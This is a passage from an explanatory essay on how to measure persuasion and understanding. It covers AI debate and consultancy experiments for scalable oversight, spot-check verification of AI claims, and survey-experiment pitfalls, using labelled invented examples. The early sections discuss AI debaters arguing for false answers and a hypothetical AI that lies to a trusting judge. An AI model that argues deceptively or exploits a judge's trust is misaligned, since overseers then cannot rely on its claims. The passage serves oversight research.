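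The results by group fit this explanation. Among people who began with the false general belief, 31% chose correctly before the debate and 48% did so on the other subtopic afterwards. Among those who began with the true belief, the figures were 73% and 71%. If the debates had mainly taught people to use an argument, the second group should have improved too, although it had only 41 people, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Asking people for their general belief again after the debate would show how many had changed it.

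The reason for the American ban is the noise of sonic booms. A stricter test, like the Station Road question, might be to ask whether that reason also justifies banning supersonic flights over the open ocean. It hardly does, since few people there would hear the boom. Knowing that supersonic aircraft exist does not help answer this question.

Scoring judges on accuracy can also penalise them for noticing a real flaw. In the same debate, the debater with the true statement said the 1973 ban had constrained a "functioning market", and cited Concorde's entry into service three years later as evidence. A careful judge might object that there can't have been much of a market in 1973. If that led them to choose the other statement, they would count as wrong.

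Accuracy can rise without anyone understanding more, too. Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of three judges at a time and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups' accuracy went from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% afterwards, the best result in the experiment. Part of such a gain can come from combining the votes. If three people decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right more often than any of them:

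0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

When groups discussed the question after the debate, their members did not become more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### What to compare debate with

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that all these comparisons with consultancy have a weakness. A judge in a debate always hears the case for the true answer, but half the time a judge in a consultancy hears only the case for the false one, so it is not surprising that debate judges do better.

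They also argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In a hypothetical procedure called OpenTrust, an AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so its judge would be very accurate. But the judge would provide no oversight, and would believe the AI just as readily if it started lying.

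Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much an AI gains by telling the truth. They compare the probability that the judge gives to the AI's answer when it argues for the true one with the probability when it argues for the false one:

agent score difference = log(probability given to the true answer) − log(probability given to the false answer)

The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. Here are some examples:

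| Procedure | When the AI argues for the true answer | When the AI argues for the false answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A consultancy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| A debate between identical AIs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

This measure is close to the truth advantage, but uses the judge's probabilities instead of counting successes. In a small trial with 100 mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate had the largest difference. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone.

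In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were more likely to be persuaded by consultants who were right, but measuring accuracy alone would have hidden this. When a consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if the consultant was wrong. Consultancy still lowered the judges' accuracy slightly because the consultants who disagreed were usually wrong.

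The criticism is right about ranking methods of oversight, but consultancy is still a useful comparison for debate. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, so the comparison can show whether debate improves on that. Neither a high score difference nor a large truth advantage shows that the judge understood the arguments.

To find out whether hearing debaters answer each other helps, researchers need judges who read both sides' arguments without the replies. *Double consultancy* comes close to this, since the judge hears from a consultant on each side, but neither responds to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports these results for an AI judge:

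| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing from both sides accounts for nearly all of that gain on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that a single criticism gave their AI judges most of the benefit of debate, and that further replies made no measurable difference. Human judges may benefit more from replies, because they can ask the debaters about anything they haven't followed.

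### Whether oversight needs understanding

If a debate only needs to reach the right verdict, it may not matter whether the judge understands why it is right. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can safely accept an AI's claim by checking small parts of it, without knowing how the AI reached it.

In their main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and checks some at random against the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, a single check that finds the overlap is enough to reject the schedule. Accepting the schedule takes many passed checks, because any one check may miss a conflict.

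Zhang and colleagues judge a procedure by two error rates. The first, δ, is the highest chance of accepting a false claim, however cleverly the AI answers. The second, γ, is the highest chance of rejecting a true claim from an honest AI. Adding checks lowers δ but raises γ, because the person or the AI may make a mistake on any check.

They illustrate this with an AI that claims to have multiplied two matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The reviewer can redo the whole multiplication, or multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 0s and 1s and see whether the results match. The random check takes much less work, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Suppose the reviewer carries out each random check correctly 99.14% of the time. The chance that a wrong product passes one check is then at most:

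1 − 0.9914 × 0.5 = 0.5043

The chance that an incorrect product passes five checks is at most 0.5043⁵, or about 3.3%. If the AI answers each check adequately 99% of the time, the chance that a correct product passes all five is at least (0.99 × 0.9914)⁵, or about 91.1%.

| Method | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a correct product |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the multiplication once | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
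| Five random checks | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |
| Target | At most 5% | At least 90% |

Only the random checks meet both targets. Redoing the multiplication would settle the matter if the reviewer never made mistakes, but the example assumes that people get such a long calculation right only 93.8% of the time. The study assumed these rates and had no human participants, so it doesn't show how reliably people would carry out the checks.

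The reviewer accepts the product without understanding how the AI calculated it, but also without deferring to the AI. The verdict depends on the results of the checks, so it would be the same if the claim came from a stranger. Petra had no such protection against a mistaken engineer. So good oversight doesn't always require understanding the argument for a claim, although somebody has to understand the task well enough to design the checks.

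Few of the questions in debate experiments can be checked this way. Software that marks quotations as genuine rules out invented evidence, but the debaters still choose what to quote, and nobody knows how often a false answer would pass this check. The engineer's letter is even harder to check. The council could find out whether drivers slow down on similar streets, but no random sample of facts can settle whether a minute of a driver's time matters less than a life. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to claims that are definitely true or false.

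Understanding is also useful after the verdict. If Lee cancels on the morning of the conference, an organiser who understands how the sessions fit together can move one without help, while an organiser who only ran the checks needs a new schedule from the AI and has to check that too.

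## Measuring agreement and understanding in one experiment

Suppose the council wants to know how far the engineer's letter changed the opinions of Mill Road residents and how well they understood its argument. One experiment can measure both. The design below is an illustration, and all its results are invented.

A researcher recruits 2,000 adults, tells them about the proposal to lower the limit from 30 to 20, and randomly assigns 400 of them to each of five groups.

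| Group | What people read next |
|---|---|
| No message | Nothing |
| Conclusion only | "A traffic engineer says the council should lower the limit." |
| Full letter | The engineer's letter, with the engineer's name and job |
| Broken letter | The same letter with one faulty step |
| Unsigned letter | The full letter with no author |

In the broken letter, the sentence "drivers on Mill Road will slow down" becomes "drivers on Mill Road will see the new signs". Drivers can see a sign without obeying it, so the letter no longer gives a reason to expect slower cars. Its length and the promised benefit are the same as in the original.

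Everyone then rates their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100. To test reconstruction, the researcher asks people to explain in their own words why a lower limit might be worth a small delay. A marker passes answers that connect the lower limit with slower cars, and slower cars with fewer deaths. To test transfer, the researcher asks people to choose one of four answers to a question about Station Road, where speed humps already slow the traffic. Neither question mentions the letter, so people who haven't read it can answer, and their scores show what people already knew.

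| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Conclusion only with no message | The engineer's word, without any reasons |
| Full letter with conclusion only | Adding the reasons to the engineer's word |
| Full letter with broken letter | The step from a lower limit to slower cars |
| Full letter with unsigned letter | Knowing that an engineer wrote it |
| Unsigned letter with no message | The argument without a named author |

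The conclusion-only group resembles the students who saw static hints in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Adding reasons also makes a message longer and more impressive, so the experiment needs the broken letter. The broken letter gives a stricter comparison than the usual one between strong and weak arguments, which often differ in the benefits promised. The unsigned letter is less well controlled, because some readers will imagine an expert author.

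### Three sets of results

With 400 people per group, chance could easily produce differences of 3 points in average agreement or 6 points in the percentage who pass a test. The first set of results shows deference.

| Group | Agreement | Passed reconstruction | Passed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 12% | 30% |
| Conclusion only | 60 | 13% | 29% |
| Full letter | 61 | 16% | 31% |
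| Broken letter | 60 | 13% | 30% |
| Unsigned letter | 51 | 15% | 30% |

The engineer's claim alone raises agreement by 10 points, and adding the reasons raises it by only 1 more. Breaking the argument makes no detectable difference to agreement, but removing the engineer's name eliminates nearly the whole effect. Hardly anyone learned the argument, and most of the people who changed their minds were like Petra.

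In the next set, people understand the letter without coming to agree with it.

| Group | Agreement | Passed reconstruction | Passed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 12% | 30% |
| Conclusion only | 51 | 13% | 31% |
| Full letter | 51 | 62% | 58% |
| Broken letter | 50 | 24% | 33% |
| Unsigned letter | 50 | 61% | 57% |

The letter taught the argument to about half the people who read it, but a researcher with only the agreement ratings would conclude that it had failed. Agreement may also have changed in both directions without showing in the average, if the letter persuaded people like Ruth and put off people like Omar. The ratings would then be more spread out after the full letter than in the no-message group.

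The last set is ambiguous.

| Group | Agreement | Passed reconstruction | Passed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 12% | 30% |
| Conclusion only | 55 | 13% | 30% |
| Full letter | 62 | 60% | 56% |
| Broken letter | 61 | 26% | 34% |
| Unsigned letter | 57 | 59% | 55% |

The engineer's name adds 5 points with or without the reasons, so some of the effect is deference. The argument adds another 7 and also greatly improves understanding. The broken letter persuaded people just as well, although far fewer of its readers could explain how a lower limit would save lives. Better understanding therefore probably doesn't explain why the argument increased agreement.

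Perhaps readers of both letters responded to the promise of saved lives, and understanding made no difference to their opinions. Or perhaps many readers of the broken letter assumed that drivers would obey the signs, and so followed a sound argument without writing it out in full. Asking those readers whether the letter's conclusion follows, and why, would help separate these explanations. If the broken letter had raised agreement no more than the engineer's unsupported claim did, the missing step would clearly have mattered.

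### Comparing only the people who understood

Leaving out everyone who failed the transfer question, to see how the letter affects people who understand it, undoes the random assignment. The five groups were alike at the start, but the letter affects who passes, so the people who pass in one group differ from those who pass in another.

Here is an example with 100 people in each of two groups, in which the letter changes nobody's opinion:

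| Type of person | Number in each group | Agreement, with or without the letter | Passes without the letter? | Passes after the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows about traffic | 20 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Wants a lower limit, so reads carefully | 40 | 70 | No | Yes |
| Isn't interested | 40 | 45 | No | No |

Average agreement is 54 in both groups, which correctly shows no effect. Among the people who passed, it is 40 in the no-message group, where only the traffic experts pass. In the group that read the letter it is:

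(20 × 40 + 40 × 70) / 60 = 60

The letter now seems to raise agreement by 20 points.

Researchers often make the mistake of dropping people who fail a check given after the message. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had done this. They also show that it can bias the results even when pass rates are equal, because different kinds of people may pass in each group.

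Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on 2,733 people. Each read a text about a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory, and the texts varied how much more effective nuclear weapons would be than conventional ones. The original researchers had excluded anyone who misreported the advantage stated in their text. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, a moderate advantage produced about as much support for a strike as a large one. Some readers had mistaken the moderate advantage for a large one, and the original rule excluded such readers even though their wrong answers were part of how the text had affected them.

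Researchers can calculate limits for the effect on people who would pass whichever group they were in, but these limits are often too wide to be useful. In the example above, 20% pass without the letter and 60% pass with it. From those figures alone, a researcher can't rule out that everyone who would pass without the letter would fail with it, in which case there would be no effect to estimate.

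Adjusting for understanding in a statistical model does not solve the problem. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) lists such adjustment among the ways researchers distort their own results. Leaving out blank answers can cause the same problem. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials replied to 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. Comparing how friendly the replies were is misleading, because the name also affected who replied. If the full letter makes people more willing to attempt the reconstruction, a researcher who marks only the completed answers will make a similar error. The researcher can avoid this by counting blanks as fails.

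The safest course is to keep all participants and report agreement and understanding for each whole group. Aronow and colleagues say that researchers can drop people who fail a check made before the message, since the message can't have affected who fails it.

### Splitting the effect into two parts

In the ambiguous results, the full letter raised agreement by 12 points. A *mediation analysis* tries to split such an effect into a part that runs through understanding and a part that doesn't. The usual estimate of the first part is:

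effect through understanding = effect of the letter on understanding × effect of understanding on agreement

The letter raised the share of people who passed reconstruction from 12% to 60%, or by 0.48. Suppose that among people who read the same text, those who passed agree 15 points more than those who failed. Then understanding seems to account for 0.48 × 15 = 7.2 of the 12 points.

The 0.48 comes from random assignment, but the 15 does not. Nobody assigned people to understand the letter. People who already wanted a lower limit may have read it more carefully, as in the previous example, and would have agreed more even if they had understood nothing. If understanding really adds only 5 points, its part of the effect is 2.4. The data from the experiment would look the same. (Final quiz scores in deliberative polls are hard to interpret for a similar reason, since they don't separate learning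 from what people brought with them.)

The calculation can also fail because people differ. Suppose half the readers learn the argument from the letter, but understanding it has no effect on their agreement. The other half learn nothing from the letter, although understanding the argument would have raised their agreement by 20 points. On average, the letter raises understanding by 0.5, and understanding raises agreement by 10 points. Multiplying these gives 5 points, but the true effect through understanding is zero, because the readers who learned the argument didn't change their minds as a result.

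A researcher could try to randomise understanding by giving half the readers a short lesson on the letter. But the lesson might also bore readers or make the letter seem more important, and the researcher would learn nothing about the readers it failed to teach. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) recommend such experiments over non-experimental analyses, but warn that they still leave some of the problems unsolved.

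*Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* describes a partial remedy, a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how much the conclusion depends on assumptions that nobody can test. For the letter, it might show how strongly prior enthusiasm would have to affect both careful reading and agreement before the estimated 7.2 points fell to zero. If a weak effect would be enough, the estimate is not reliable.

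### Guessing and marking

People who don't know the answer to the Station Road question can still guess it. If they guess evenly among the four options, a quarter of them will be right, and the share who really know is:

share who know = (share correct − 0.25) / 0.75

In the second set of results, 30% were correct without a message and 58% after the full letter. The formula turns these into about 7% and 44%. The raw scores therefore understate the gain, showing 28 points instead of about 37.

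But people don't always guess evenly. One of the wrong answers might be that a lower limit would help a lot because lower limits save lives. Petra would choose it confidently. If many people do the same, fewer than a quarter of those who don't know will be right by luck, and the formula will subtract too much.

People are less likely to get written answers right by luck, but written answers are harder to mark. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models marked 631 answers by German students of economics, medicine and related subjects. They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 when markers agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Values above 0.8 are good.

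| What the human markers judged | Alpha across the tasks |
|---|---|
| How coherent the answer was, from 0 to 3 | 0.23 to 0.64 |
| How many arguments it gave, up to 4 | 0.31 to 0.60 |
| Total score | 0.57 to 0.75 |

These markers had trouble with coherence even though they had practised together beforehand. Anyone scoring reconstructions may have the same trouble, because that also requires judging how the parts of an answer connect. The totals were more reliable than most of the separate judgements, so it should help to mark several specific points, such as whether the answer says that cars will slow down, and add up the marks. Even simple yes-or-no questions can be hard to mark consistently. On one task, alpha was only 0.04 for whether the answer reached a clear conclusion.

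Alpha can also be low when markers nearly always agree. On another task, markers judged whether each student had made a serious attempt. They all agreed on 93% of answers, but alpha was 0.15. Almost every student had made a serious attempt, so agreement would be high by chance alone. Researchers should therefore report the percentage agreement too.

For 91 of 103 criteria, Baumartz and colleagues found at least one combination of model and instructions that could replace a human marker without lowering agreement. But only about 15% of the results for individual criteria showed no drop. A researcher has to choose one combination in advance, and should test it on answers that weren't used to choose it. The study used only open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own computers, and stronger models may do better. A model that agrees with human markers can still be wrong, particularly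 when the markers disagree with each other.

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results on how well language models mark short answers by schoolchildren, many of them from models that are now old. The models agreed with human markers less on reading questions, which need more interpretation, than on science questions. Questions that people marked consistently were not reliably easier for models. So even if people find reconstructions easy to mark, a researcher can't assume that a model will mark them well.

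Most studies of this kind use *quadratic weighted kappa*. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) explains that this measure allows for agreement by chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Correlation can be a misleading measure of agreement. If a person gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 marks and a model gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect although they never agree.

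A marker who is always one point too harsh does little damage in the five-group experiment, because the differences between groups stay the same. Being generous to only one group is worse. People who have just read the letter can borrow its phrases, and a model that rewards fluent wording might pass them even if they haven't connected the premises. To detect this, people should also mark a random sample of answers from every group, without knowing which group each answer came from or how far its writer agreed with the proposal. They could also check the answers that the model marks with the least confidence. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer et al., 2026) studies ways of identifying these.

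### Wanting to please the researcher

Someone who reads a letter in favour of a lower limit and is then asked about the limit may guess that the researcher hopes for agreement. Psychologists call the resulting bias an *experimenter demand effect*. It is more likely to distort the ratings than the tests of understanding, because Petra can change her rating to please a researcher but can't reconstruct the argument correctly just by wanting to.

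Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for such effects by repeating five well-known experiments, including the one about the Ku Klux Klan rally, with more than 12,000 people. They told some participants the expected result. This made more people aware of the hypothesis but did not bring the results closer to it.

They also offered some people a bonus of 25 cents for supporting the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased the effect in one experiment by 14 percentage points. It made no detectable difference in samples from Qualtrics, a survey company. Evidently many people can't or won't help a researcher, even for money. Without any hint, 33% picked the right hypothesis from six or seven options, or only about a fifth after correcting for guessing.

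Mummolo and Peterson estimate that, on their most pessimistic assumptions, demand adds 2 or 3 percentage points to a typical effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) encouraged people to give the answers the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks, and estimated limits on the bias that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If the ratings of the Mill Road proposal have a standard deviation of 25, that is about 3 points. A bias that size could not explain the 12-point effect of the full letter, but it could account for much of the 5-point effect of the engineer's word in the ambiguous results.

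These findings are reassuring about people who read a short text in an online survey, but they are weaker evidence about people who have spent nine minutes talking to a friendly chatbot or a weekend with the organisers of a deliberative poll.

### Tests that change what people think

Asking people to explain an argument can make them think about it for the first time, so if they take the test of understanding before they rate their agreement, the rating may reflect the test as well as the letter. If they give the rating first, they may write their explanation to justify it.

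The remedy is to randomise the order within each group. Suppose it makes these differences to average agreement:

| | Rating first | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 50 |
| Full letter | 62 | 56 |
| *Effect of the letter* | *12* | *6* |

The 12-point effect is a better guide to how the letter affects newspaper readers, who don't sit a test afterwards. The drop to 6 suggests that the letter is less persuasive to people who have had to work through its argument. A researcher who gave everyone the test first would have reported half the effect without knowing it. Splitting each group leaves only 200 people in each half, so the researcher needs a larger sample to detect small differences.

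Questions about participants raise a similar difficulty. A researcher might want to know whether the engineer's name matters more to people who trust engineers. Asking about trust before the letter may draw attention to the author, and asking afterwards means the letter may affect the answer. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice using an experiment in Kenya. The experiment tested whether politicians' speeches about land appealed more to people who felt their land was insecure. Its researchers randomised whether they asked about land security before or after the speech.

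Blackwell and colleagues show that researchers who place the questions at random still can't tell how far trust or insecurity changes a message's effect unless they also assume something about how the questions influence people. They cite two recent studies in which placement made little difference, though one includes a warning against generalising from its result. In the Mill Road experiment, the researcher could ask about trust in engineers in a separate survey a few weeks before anyone sees the letter, so that most people will have forgotten the question by the time they read it.
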